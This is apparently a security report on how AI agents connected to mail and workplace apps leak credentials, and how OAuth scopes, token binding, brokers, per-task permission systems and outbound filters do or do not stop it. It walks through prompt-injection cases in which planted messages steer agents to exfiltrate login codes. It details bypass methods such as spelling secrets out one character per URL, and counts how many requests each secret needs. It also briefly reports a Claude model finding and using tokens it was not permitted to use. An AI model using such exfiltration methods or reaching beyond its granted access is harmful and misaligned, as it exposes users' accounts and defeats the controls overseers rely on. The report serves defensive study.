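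Checking which tool an agent uses can still stop cruder attacks. In one example from *ToolFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise a Slack conversation, and a message in it tells the agent to find a private document on a cloud drive and send it to an outside address. Summarising Slack doesn't require the drive, so a check on tools alone could block the attempt. In another example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker's message gives a different account number. The agent calls the expected payment tool whichever number it uses, so a defence has to establish whether the number came from the bill.

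Private information can leak in the same way, through the arguments of a tool that the agent was supposed to call. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models prepared a product offer for an invented customer whose profile listed age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A memo that an attacker could have written claimed the offer had to include these details. The researchers ran 120 trials on five model configurations from DeepSeek and Anthropic. In 90 trials, a written policy told the model not to use protected fields, but in 40 of those 90 the model still put some of these fields into the tool's arguments.

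Stricter wording helped some models more than others. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models disclosed no profile details, while the three Claude models disclosed some in 8 of 18 trials. The test was small and used no credentials, and the researchers recorded the proposed tool calls without sending them. It does show why permission to use a tool is a poor guide to what information will be sent through it. The model was allowed to see the profile and prepare the offer, but the tool permission didn't cover which profile details could go into the offer.

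### Two traces that pass the same check

Even a check that examined every argument could miss a leak if it considered each call separately. A little notation makes the reason clearer.

Let A(g) be the set of calls that a grant g permits. An agent with grants g₁ to gₖ may make any call in the set

P = A(g₁) ∪ A(g₂) ∪ … ∪ A(gₖ) ∪ N

where ∪ means "combined with" and N contains the calls that need no grant, such as opening a public web page. A trace is the sequence of calls c₁, c₂, …, cₙ that the agent makes during a task, and rᵢ is the result of call cᵢ. The permission system accepts a trace if every call in it belongs to P.

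A leak depends on how two calls in the trace are related. The first call, cᵢ, returns a result rᵢ that contains a secret. A later call, cⱼ, has an argument that depends on that secret and sends it to someone who shouldn't have it.

The table shows two traces from the mail agent. The calls are identical in both to make the comparison as hard as possible.

| | Harmless trace | Leaking trace |
|---|---|---|
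| First call, c₁ | Read the mail from 1 to 7 June | Read the mail from 1 to 7 June |
| Relevant part of the result, r₁ | A newsletter links to article 482913 on a small website | A bank sends the code 482913, and a stranger's email tells the agent to add it to the address of the same website |
| Second call, c₂ | Open page 482913 on that website | Open page 482913 on that website |
| Is every call in P? | Yes | Yes |
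| Source of the number | The newsletter's link | The bank's message |

The permission system receives identical calls in both traces, so it has to treat them alike. The second call leaks a code in one trace and fetches an article in the other, and the traces differ only in what the first call returned. In a real attack, the calls would seldom match legitimate ones exactly, but a scope check doesn't depend on the calls' arguments.

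The user can stop the leak by removing the page-opening tool from P, but then the agent can't open the newsletter's article either. Since the two traces consist of the same calls, any P that permits the harmless one also permits the leak. To accept one and reject the other, a check would need information about where the number came from.

Forbidding the agent from using one call's result in the next call wouldn't work either, because the newsletter's link also came from the mailbox. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes passing one tool's output into another tool's input as both fundamental to multi-step tasks and the source of the risk. A useful rule has to distinguish between parts of a result and between recipients.

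Surapani and colleagues give "read a sensitive file, then send an email" as an example in which neither action is forbidden alone. They rated ten types of security mechanism on whether each could limit what an agent does with information it has combined from several tools. Two were rated "partial", including information-flow control, which labels data and tracks it between tools, and none scored higher. Two of the researchers assigned the ratings from published work, so a company could have a better system that it hasn't described.

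### Who sees both calls

In the leaking trace, the mail provider receives only the first call and the attacker's website receives only the second. Only the agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, handles both.

Surapani and colleagues work through a similar case to find out where a check could stop it. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The outcome depends on what each checkpoint knows:

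- A check beside the model sees the proposed email and its recipient. It doesn't know that the content came from an invitation unless another part of the system supplies that information.
- A check in the mail tool can refuse all outside recipients, but it can't tell this email from one that the user requested.
- The mail service sees a valid token and an outside address. Without information about the task, it must either block all outside mail or let this message through.
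- The runtime can connect the email with the invitation, provided that it keeps a record of where each piece of text came from.

However, the runtime can miss some calls. An agent may start a second agent that calls the mail tool directly, bypassing the first agent's checks. A rule at the mail service would still apply. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places, because no single place has both information about the task and control over access to the service.

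This also limits what Google or Microsoft could achieve by improving their scopes. A provider could withhold messages that look like sign-in codes, for example, but it can't judge what the agent will do with the messages it releases, so whoever builds the runtime has to do that.

### When two grants are both the smallest

Although scopes can't be used to distinguish the two traces, a smaller grant leaves less to steal. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. It assumes that someone can tell which of two grants is smaller when both are enough for the task.

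Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption on Google's and Microsoft's tables of which permissions authorise which actions. The Google data covered 23,852 methods (individual actions) in 517 APIs. The Microsoft Graph data covered 22,305 bindings, each linking a permission to an action.

Xu counted one grant as smaller than another if the larger grant permitted everything the smaller one did, and more. If two grants each permit something the other doesn't, neither is smaller. A task may therefore have several minimal grants. They permit different things, but none can be reduced without making the task impossible to complete.

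This was the case for 29.8%, 30.7% or 33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of permission, and for 3.2% of Google resource tasks. Each Google resource task covered all the methods for one type of object. The 33.3% figure is based on only 24 tasks, while the other two Graph figures are each based on at least 450. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes.

To read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent could use a grant that permits 286 methods, 144 of which change something. It could also use a nominally read-only grant that permits 565 methods across many more services, and Xu counted 61 of those methods as making changes. An administrator who worries about damage might prefer the second grant because fewer of its methods make changes, while one who worries about exposure might prefer the first because it covers fewer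 services.

Any one of several minimal grants lets a program edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, but the narrowest permits 6 operations and the broadest permits 265. Microsoft also gives its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the levels don't always separate broad permissions from narrow ones. It assigns level 4 both to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses where programs request particular actions) and to an alternative that reaches 11.

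Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables because there are no public data on which tasks agents perform in practice. The percentages therefore describe how the two companies designed their permissions, not how often a working agent faces such a choice or how often credentials leak.

The number of operations a grant permits may be the wrong measure of leak risk. A read-only grant can expose every code in the mailbox, and a send-only grant gives an attacker a way to send data out. Neither grant includes the other, and the danger comes from an agent holding both.

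An agent can't reliably choose permissions for its user either. Xu offered six leading models minimal and larger grants for 285 Graph tasks and told them to choose the one that gave the least extra authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one.

### What Microsoft 365 apps request

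An administrator can compare grants only if the permissions are visible. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected over 8,000 apps that connect to Microsoft 365 but found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069.

What people can learn about an app's permissions before installing it depends on where they install it. The researchers compared three ways of installing a Wikipedia app, through Word, Teams and Microsoft's general marketplace, and only Teams gave any information about permissions beforehand. To find permissions that weren't shown, they automatically installed apps in a test organisation and looked up what Microsoft had granted. This often failed, and some apps requested no permissions, so the missing information doesn't mean that thousands of developers were hiding permissions.

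Longo and colleagues then grouped the 1,069 apps by purpose and searched each group for unusual permissions. Three statistical methods all flagged 139 apps, or 13%. Some requests were plausible but very broad. The mind-mapping app Mindomo needs to save files, but the permission it requested covered every file in the organisation. Other requests were harder to explain, such as the project-management app monday.com requesting permission to read and change how everyone in the organisation signs in.

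The rarity of a permission is not a reliable sign of risk. The researchers flagged some apps because they requested access to only a single team or chat, which is good practice but rare. Two notification apps could read Teams conversations but did not stand out, because many similar apps could too. The study covered apps in general and looked only at the permissions they requested, so it doesn't show that any of them misused its access.

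### Connectors that change after consent

A connector can gain new abilities after an administrator has reviewed it. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors that were already available in the two products. In that time, 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it, and some of these tools can send email. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, including four that ChatGPT's directory marks as destructive. Slack's went from 14 to 32 and can now invite people to channels and edit messages.

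Over the same period, PromptArmor counted only 86 new OAuth scopes. Slack, Brex and Dropbox appear to account for 57 of them, so most connectors that added tools probably didn't request any new scopes. Many of the new tools presumably used permissions that the connectors already had, or needed none.

OAuth allows this because a scope limits what a token can do, but the tools may use only part of the access it permits. Google's Gmail server, for example, has no sending tool. If Google added one, existing tokens with the gmail.compose scope would already cover it, so users who approved the connector when it could only write drafts wouldn't need to consent again.

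If a new tool does need a wider scope than the user has granted, OAuth protects the user, because the old token won't work for that tool. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, which announces new features, including the ability to write data, tells administrators to review the scopes and authorise them again where necessary. But people who have used a connector for months may well click "Allow" without reading the new list of permissions.

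A connector can change an agent's behaviour without adding a tool, through text that an OAuth consent screen doesn't show. PromptArmor recorded 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, which the model uses to decide when to call a tool. By the end of June, 283 connectors were adding instructions to the model's context. One of them, Aleph, told agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results, and PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work.

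PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, and its headline figure of one change every nine minutes includes both corrected descriptions and more serious changes, such as new tools for deleting files. The study didn't report that any of the changes had led to a leak, but it does show that a review in May could be out of date by July.

The companies that run the agents offer some protection through their own settings, which can disable a tool even if the OAuth token would permit it. According to OpenAI, administrators can choose for many, but not all, apps whether ChatGPT enables all new actions, only those that read data, or none. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that, for custom MCP servers on its larger business plans, new actions stay off until an administrator selects them. Claude also has a permission setting for each tool, according to PromptArmor's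 *The risks of connectors in your AI applications*.

These controls still apply to types of action, and sorting actions into reads and writes is a poor way to tell which ones can leak data. Opening a web page looks like a harmless read, but the address can carry a code to an attacker. An administrator who allows new actions only if they are reads could therefore allow the one tool an attacker needs.

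## How much do narrower or shorter-lived tokens help?

Developers and administrators can make an OAuth connection safer by requesting fewer permissions, making the token expire sooner, or tying it to one app or service. These measures protect the integration token fairly well, but most do little to protect credentials in messages. An agent that leaks a login code has usually read it with a valid token, through the connector the user authorized for that purpose.

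The table applies both tests to the standard measures. RFC numbers identify the documents that define internet standards.

| Measure | What it does | Integration token | Credentials in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate read and send grants | Let an agent hold one permission without the other | A stolen token does less | Protected only if the agent has no other outbound tool |
| Metadata-only scopes | Withhold message bodies | A stolen token reveals less | Mostly protected |
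| Short expiry | Ends each access token after minutes or hours | Protected unless the thief also has the refresh token | Not protected |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties a token to a key held by the app | Protected unless the thief can also use the key | Not protected |
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707) | Tie a token to one service | Protected from reuse at other services | Not protected |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Replaces a token with a new one for the next service | The next service never receives the original | Not protected |
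| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Add specific values to a permission | A stolen token does less | Protected only if the provider offers limits on individual messages |

### Narrower grants

A read-only token stops a hijacked agent from forwarding a reset link through the account, but the agent can still leak the link if it has a browser or another outbound tool. A user could let one agent read mail and another send it, but this doesn't help if the first agent can pass text to the second.

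Finding the narrowest grant can take some thought. Gmail has 14 scopes, and Xu found seven among which no scope covers everything that another of the seven permits.

Metadata-only scopes, such as gmail.metadata and Microsoft's Mail.ReadBasic, keep most credentials away from the agent. Reset links, pasted passwords and API keys are nearly always in message bodies, which the agent can't read with these scopes. Login codes are a partial exception because some services put them in the subject line, which both scopes include.

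Restricting an agent to metadata makes it much less useful. It can still sort messages, find unanswered threads and report who wrote and when, but it can't summarise a message or draft a sensible reply. Letting it read the bodies of three chosen threads would be a good compromise, but Gmail has no scope for that. The connector would have to enforce the limit itself, using a token that permits much more.

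A mail provider could in principle use Rich Authorization Requests to offer access to only one sender's messages or one week's mail. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) explain in *OAuthHub* that such changes are slow to arrive because a provider has to alter its interfaces, keep existing apps working, and give developers a long time to switch.

### How MCP apps ask for scopes

Under the Model Context Protocol rules published in July, apps should start with few scopes and request more when they need them (*Authorization*, 2026).

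1. The app contacts an MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and should name the scopes it requires.
2. The app requests those scopes. If the server named none, the app requests every scope on the server's published list.
3. If a later action needs more access, the server refuses that action and names the missing scopes. The app then requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones.

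The second step works well only if the published list is short. The list is meant to contain the minimum scopes needed for basic use, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. An app that connects to a server with such a list may request every scope at once.

The third step adds scopes without removing any when the task ends. Adding scopes gradually does little harm within a single task. In Xu's generated Google workflows, the scopes acquired one step at a time were no larger than the smallest grant for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of cases. The greater risk is probably the access that remains afterwards. An agent that needed to send one message in June may still have permission to send in December.

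MCP makes authorisation optional, and its authorisation rules don't cover servers that run on the user's computer and exchange text directly with the agent's app. Such servers should instead take credentials from the computer's environment, which is where the coding assistant in Udinmwen's report found production passwords.

### Expiry and refresh tokens

A thief can use a copied access token only until it expires. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived access tokens. It also requires refresh-token rotation for public clients, which are apps that can't store a secret securely, such as one that runs entirely on a laptop. Each time the app uses a refresh token, the server issues a new one and stops accepting the old one. If a thief and the app both try to use the same refresh token, the server detects the reuse on the second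 attempt.

A short-lived token may still last long enough for a thief to steal data. In the Drift breach, the last export from Cloudflare's account took about three minutes. A thief who has the refresh token can also keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token or rotation exposes its theft.

An app's connection to an account usually lasts much longer than an access token. According to Li, Tian and Jin, most providers end an app's access only if the app hasn't used it for six months, and a few never end it. An agent that checks the mail every morning would keep its access indefinitely.

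Making access tokens expire doesn't stop an agent from leaking a login code, because the agent can get a new one and read the code seconds after it arrives. Ending the agent's whole connection to the mailbox does help. If a user connects an agent for one afternoon's work and access ends that evening, an attacker's email that arrives the next day can't make the agent search the mailbox.

### Tying a token to an app or a service

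Ordinary access tokens work for anyone who has them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to tie a token to the app that requested it.

1. The app creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can share.
2. When it requests a token, it includes the public key and signs the request with the private one. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, ties the new token to that public key.
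3. Each time the app uses the token, it signs a new proof. The proof includes the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The mail service checks the signature against the public key and refuses the request if they don't match.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proofs that DPoP requires. DPoP might have stopped the Drift intruder if Salesloft had kept the private keys where the intruder could neither copy nor use them. It would help much less if an agent stored the key and the token in the same configuration file, because anyone who could read the file would get both.

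The specification isn't designed to stop malicious code running inside the legitimate app, because such code can use the app's key. Hijacking an agent has a similar effect. The hijacked agent requests the bank's latest message, the connector signs the request as usual, and the mail service accepts it. The signed proof doesn't include search terms or the request body, so it wouldn't show that the agent was looking for a login code.

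Resource indicators limit where a token works. When an app requests a token, it names the service that will receive the token, and other services should reject it. Apps have to send a token to every service they call, so without this limit, a malicious service could try the token elsewhere.

MCP requires apps to name the service a token is for, and requires MCP servers to reject tokens issued for other services. But this only works if the authorisation server supports it. Fett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that restricting tokens to one service had proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". Even when the restriction works, a token for the mail service gives access to all the mail its scopes permit.

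### Passing tokens along

An MCP server often stands between the agent's app and another company's service. The app needs one token to use the MCP server, and the server needs another to use the service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a server from forwarding the token it received to another service, for several reasons. The app could use such a token to bypass the MCP server's limits and monitoring. The other service's logs could show the wrong source for requests. If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one could use it at the others.

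The server can get a separate token through token exchange. It presents the token it received to an authorisation server, which returns a new one for the next service. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that token exchange can represent both delegation and impersonation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, whereas in delegation it also identifies the agent acting for them, so the logs can show which of the two made a request.

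The MCP specification doesn't require token exchange. Stack Overflow's *is that allowed authentication and authorization in model context protocol* (2026) explains that the specification leaves open how a server proves its identity to the services behind it.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to manage. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding agent that hands part of a developer's work to a ticketing agent, which would require several nested tokens. Each token's contents are fixed once it is issued, so it can't adapt if circumstances change. Ibrahim and Li add that OAuth 2.1, the newer version that MCP uses, treats delegation and scopes the same way as OAuth 2.0.

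These precautions apply to tokens and don't change the messages. Even if each service in the chain uses its own correctly issued token, a login code in a message still travels back through all of them as ordinary text.

### Token brokers

A token broker is a separate service that holds the integration token, so that the agent can't come across it in a file or setting. The agent's software sends the broker a request, such as a search for mail from Ariel. The broker checks that the agent is allowed to make the request, attaches the token, calls Gmail and returns the messages, so the agent never has a token that Gmail would accept.

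A broker could have prevented the incidents in which Claude Opus 4.6 found GitHub and Slack tokens and used them without permission, if nobody had also left copies of the tokens on the computer. The agent still needs a credential to use the broker, and a thief could steal it, but it would work only at the broker, which can limit or cancel it. The disadvantage is that a broker with many customers holds many tokens in one place, as Drift did.

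A broker that returns whole messages also returns the login codes in them. But the broker is a convenient place to remove data before an agent receives it.

### Filtering mail on the user's device

Li, Tian and Jin built OAuthHub, which combines a broker with a filter. It runs on the user's own computer or phone and holds the tokens there. An app's developer writes a manifest, a short machine-readable description of what data the app needs and when. The user can review it before agreeing.

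For example, Uber's travel feature needs to know when a user's flights are, but Gmail offers no permission for flight confirmations alone, so Uber has to request access to the whole mailbox. With OAuthHub, the user's device fetches the mail, finds the messages with flight details, extracts the dates and sends only the dates to Uber.

A personal device is often switched off, so the researchers examined when 62 apps that used Google's OAuth interfaces needed data. Seven needed it only during installation, 36 when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule, though those 19 could usually wait until the device was back on. Fifty of the 62 requested more access than their descriptions suggested they needed.

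The researchers then wrote manifests for 218 apps from the Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub marketplaces. Filtering out irrelevant items could reduce the data that 161 of them received, and 139 needed only some fields of each item. OAuthHub couldn't support six apps because they had to respond to other people's actions while the user was offline. One of these starts a software build when a colleague submits code.

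This study shows that people can write suitable filters for a wide range of apps, but the researchers built working versions of only three examples, so it doesn't show that all the apps would keep working. In another test, 18 computer science students wrote filters for several tasks, including collecting receipts from Gmail. When the researchers ran the filters on 500 of their own emails, an average of 96% of the messages stayed on the device.

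The filter delayed each request by an average of about 0.2 seconds on a computer and 0.85 seconds on a phone. Users have to install the software, and developers have to choose to support it. OAuthHub is designed for well-intentioned developers, and a developer who wanted access to the whole mailbox could keep using Google's ordinary sign-in.

A filter like Uber's would protect credentials in messages very well for an agent with a narrow job, because login codes, reset links and an attacker's instructions would never reach the agent. A stranger could send a fake flight confirmation, but only a false date would get through. The receipt collector is less safe because it receives whole attachments, which can contain instructions.

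### Removing login codes and reset links

A general mail agent can't use such a narrow filter, because nobody knows in advance what the user will ask for. Its filter would have to let through everything except credentials.

Some credentials are fairly easy to recognise. Login codes and reset links come in automated messages with predictable wording, and many API keys have a distinctive format. But a password a colleague typed into a message may look like any other word.

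A filter that catches 99% of login codes may still offer little protection against a determined attacker, who can request reset emails from one site after another until the filter misses one. It might miss, for example, an email from a small shop that writes in another language.

The user also loses some useful functions. The agent can no longer answer "what's the code the bank just sent?" or finish signing up for a service that emails a confirmation link. A strict filter might also hide a hotel's door code or a flight's booking reference. If the filter removes the whole message, the agent can't warn the user about a password reset they didn't request.

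Removing only the code or link would avoid the last problem, because the agent could still report that the bank had sent a code at 9.14. Another option is to withhold new mail from the agent for an hour. Most login codes would expire in that time, so the filter wouldn't have to recognise them. But the agent couldn't help with urgent messages, some reset links would still work, and the delay wouldn't protect API keys.

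Li, Tian and Jin measured how much irrelevant mail their filters removed. They didn't measure how many credentials the filters caught, so a mailbox owner can't use their 96% result to judge how well a filter for login codes would work.

### Permissions for one task

A system can limit what an agent may do during a particular task instead of reducing what it reads. MiniScope, a 2025 framework by Zhu and colleagues, does this with existing OAuth scopes. According to Xu, it identifies which scopes include the actions allowed by other scopes, calculates a minimal set for the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve that set. Zhu and colleagues applied MiniScope to the scopes of ten applications.

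For a request to summarise the week's mail, MiniScope should leave out permission to send. This would remove one way for a hijacked agent to leak a code, and Google wouldn't have to change anything. But if the task includes sending an email, the scope doesn't restrict the recipient or the text. When several minimal sets of permissions would work for a task, MiniScope's choice depends on the weights its designers gave each permission.

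Sharma and colleagues designed PAuth, which also checks the arguments of each call. PAuth treats the user's request as the permission. Each service independently determines what call it should receive and accepts only a call that matches.

In one paper's main example, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't change it. The agent's software sends the signed text to Citi and Chase.
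2. A language model at each company translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software extracts the part that concerns that company's own service, which the researchers call a slice. Chase's slice describes one transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance, as Citi expects. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the value and where it came from.
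4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the transfer.

If *b* is the balance in Citi's envelope, *a* the amount of the transfer and *r* its recipient, Chase accepts the call only if

b > 1000, a = b/4 and r = the user's Citi account.

Here *b* is 1,200, so *a* has to be 300. If a hijacked agent tries to send $301, or to send $300 to someone called John, Chase asks the user about that payment.

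Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an argument, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. When a call was blocked, the service asked the user for permission, so a user who clicks "Allow" without reading could still approve a harmful call.

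PAuth also handles a stolen integration token well, because no permission outlasts the task. A thief can't sign a new request in the user's name, so an unexpected call would trigger a question to the user.

### What PAuth assumes

PAuth accepted all 100 tasks only after the researchers made some of them more specific. With the original wording, it accepted 71 without asking the user anything. One original task was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels, using details from a message from Bob. The revised version gave her name, email address and the two channels.

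People often use an agent to avoid looking up such details. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent find them first, add them to the request and highlight them for the user to confirm. An attacker who can alter or fake a message from Bob could then get a false address into the request before the user signs it, and PAuth relies on the user to notice. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a manipulated prompt may lead to a broader permission than the user intended.

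The translation also has to be correct. GPT-4.1 translated every task and three other models translated subsets of them, and none made errors. The model receives only the request and the descriptions of the available tools, so an attacker can't reach it through a web page. If its output breaks the required format three times in a row, PAuth authorises nothing and prompts the user about each call.

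Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's exact amount and account number. This is convincing for random errors, but a plausible misreading is more worrying. If a model read "send this to the team" as including an outside contractor on the same thread, PAuth would authorise the wrong recipient.

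Finally, the services have to adopt PAuth. Each one needs a language model and has to process the request separately, at an average cost of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests. Each also sees the full text of the user's request, which may reveal more than it would otherwise learn. For services that don't adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and makes the checks for them, though security then depends on that proxy.

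### When the destination doesn't cooperate

PAuth can protect a credential if the agent tries to send it through a service that uses PAuth. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the week's mail, and an attacker's message makes the agent try to forward a password reset link. If Gmail used PAuth, it would ask the user before sending the email, because the user's request didn't call for it.

Tasks that involve writing are harder because PAuth can't predict what a language model will write. It treats that text as a value that matches nothing. If the user asks the agent to email the summary to a manager, Gmail would presumably have to ask for approval every time, and the user would have to notice any login code in the text.

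The agent can also open web pages, so it can send a stolen code to an attacker by opening the attacker's address. PAuth doesn't prevent this, because it relies on the service that receives a call to check it. Here that service is the attacker's server, which can skip the check, and the call never goes through Gmail.

The check would have to happen before the request is sent, for example in the page-opening tool. This is technically possible because PAuth can run inside any MCP server. But the agent has to find the addresses of the newsletter articles in the mail, and if a model picks them out of ordinary text, PAuth can't verify them. The user would then have to approve every article and check each address for a stray six-digit code.

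Even a perfect check in that tool would cover only the pages the agent opens with it. An image that loads with the agent's answer, or a DNS lookup from a sandbox, would bypass the tool.

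## How much does restricting outbound traffic help?

Egress controls limit what data may leave a system and where it may go. They can cover channels that a check in a single tool misses, such as images and sandboxed code, and they still work after an attacker has gotten the model to try to send a secret.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A detector looking for suspicious text from outsiders would have found none, because the employee had entered the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on Claude's environment would have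 helped, by blocking the outbound request and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

Operators can restrict outbound traffic in four main ways. From mildest to strictest, they can filter outgoing content for secrets, check each web address, allow only listed destinations, or cut off the network while the agent has private data.

### Filtering outgoing content

A content filter lets the agent contact any site but inspects what it sends. Many API keys have a distinctive format, so a filter can catch an agent that carelessly pastes one into a web form. The filter rarely blocks legitimate requests, because few of them contain anything that looks like a key.

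Login codes are much harder to recognise. A six-digit number could also be an order number, a date or the number of a newsletter article, so a filter that blocks every six-digit number to catch the codes will also break ordinary links.

An attacker can also disguise the secret. In ShadowLeak, the model encoded the data before sending it. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that automatically fetched link previews, and malicious links got it to make unintended requests about 89% of the time. The paper also tested splitting the secret across several requests, so that a filter checking each request separately would find only fragments. Splitting reduced Leak@1, a measure of successful leaks, by 73%, so a filter that forces attackers to split secrets may prevent some leaks.

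The filter also has to inspect outbound requests. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks on the assistant's written answer found nothing wrong, because the answer was harmless and the data went out in the background.

### Why OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses

An address check looks at where a request is going and whether the agent has changed the address. OpenAI has revised its check several times. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls reporting leaks through images in early 2023. OpenAI added its first check that December but didn't explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found ways around it, and OpenAI had left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

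After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. Adding a login code to an attacker's address, even in encoded form, creates a new address, which ChatGPT would refuse to open. Ordinary links continued to work, but the rule also prevents an agent from building, for example, the address of a search page with the user's query in it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed how to get around the rule without altering any web address. The attacker's email supplied a separate address for each letter, each digit and a space. It told ChatGPT to find some private information and spell it out by opening the matching addresses in order. The attacker's server recorded which addresses ChatGPT opened, and so received the text one character at a time.

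To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Ten positions required 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. As in ShadowLeak, the user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and the requests came from OpenAI's servers.

Zvika Babo of Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025. Three days later, he sent a version of the attack that had worked in every test. Bugcrowd reproduced it the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, more than eleven weeks after the first report. Radware's published example spelled out a person's name, but the method works for any short text.

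### How many requests a secret needs

Choosing among fixed addresses conveys information, much as pressing keys on a keyboard does. The amount can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If an attacker can tell *N* addresses apart, each request conveys up to log₂ *N* bits. For 26 letters and 10 digits, that is

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits.

A secret chosen at random from *M* equally likely values contains log₂ *M* bits. The attacker therefore needs at least

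n = log₂ M / log₂ N

requests, rounded up to a whole number. The table gives the results for 36 addresses and for 1,000.

| Secret | Information | Requests with 36 addresses | Requests with 1,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 19.9 bits | 4 | 2 |
| Reset link with a random 128-bit string | 128 bits | 25 | 13 |
| Random 40-character API key, using 64 possible symbols | 240 bits | 47 | 25 |
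| One gigabyte of data | 8 billion bits | About 1.5 billion | About 800 million |

Four requests with 36 options each are enough to send a six-digit login code, because they allow 36⁴ = 1,679,616 combinations and there are only a million possible codes. Radware's method uses one request per character, so it needs six.

Radware's method also converts capitals to lowercase, which would damage a random API key. About 32 of the 40 characters in the table's example would be letters, and not knowing which were capitals would leave the attacker with billions of possible keys. The conversion offers no lasting protection, though, because the attacker can add 26 addresses for the capitals.

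A limit on the number of requests can protect a large archive, but it does little to protect a credential. An agent reading a week's newsletters might open a dozen pages, and an attacker needs only four requests to get a six-digit login code. Even a limit of three would be too high. Three requests, each to one of 36 addresses, can be made in 46,656 different ways, which is enough to narrow a million possible codes to about 21. If the site allows a few wrong guesses, the attacker has a reasonable chance of signing in.

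### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's December fix let ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had entered it in the chat, according to Creative Collaboration.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the broader system, which uses a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' accounts or conversations. Before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it hasn't, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

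An address that an agent has just created from someone's reset link is very unlikely to be in the index. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the system Safe Url and says it also covers page visits in the company's Atlas browser and in Deep Research.

The main drawback is that many harmless addresses aren't in a public index. Newsletters often give each reader a slightly different link to count clicks, and a shared document may have an address that only its recipients know. The user has to approve these or do without them.

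The system doesn't close the channel completely, because an attacker can let each public page stand for a character and spell out data through the order in which the agent requests the pages. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit. With thousands of pages, each request would convey more information. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its paper on the system.

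He suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or storing the first copy so that a second visit sends no request. Neither would do much to protect a login code. If each of 36 pages can be used only once, four visits still allow

36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720

different sequences, which is enough for every six-digit code. The limit matters more for long secrets. Visiting any or all of the 36 pages once each, in any order, conveys at most about 140 bits, too few for the 240-bit API key. The attacker would need more pages.

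Still, Rehberger calls the system a significant improvement. One of his remaining concerns is that a developer at OpenAI might build a new feature without connecting it to the check.

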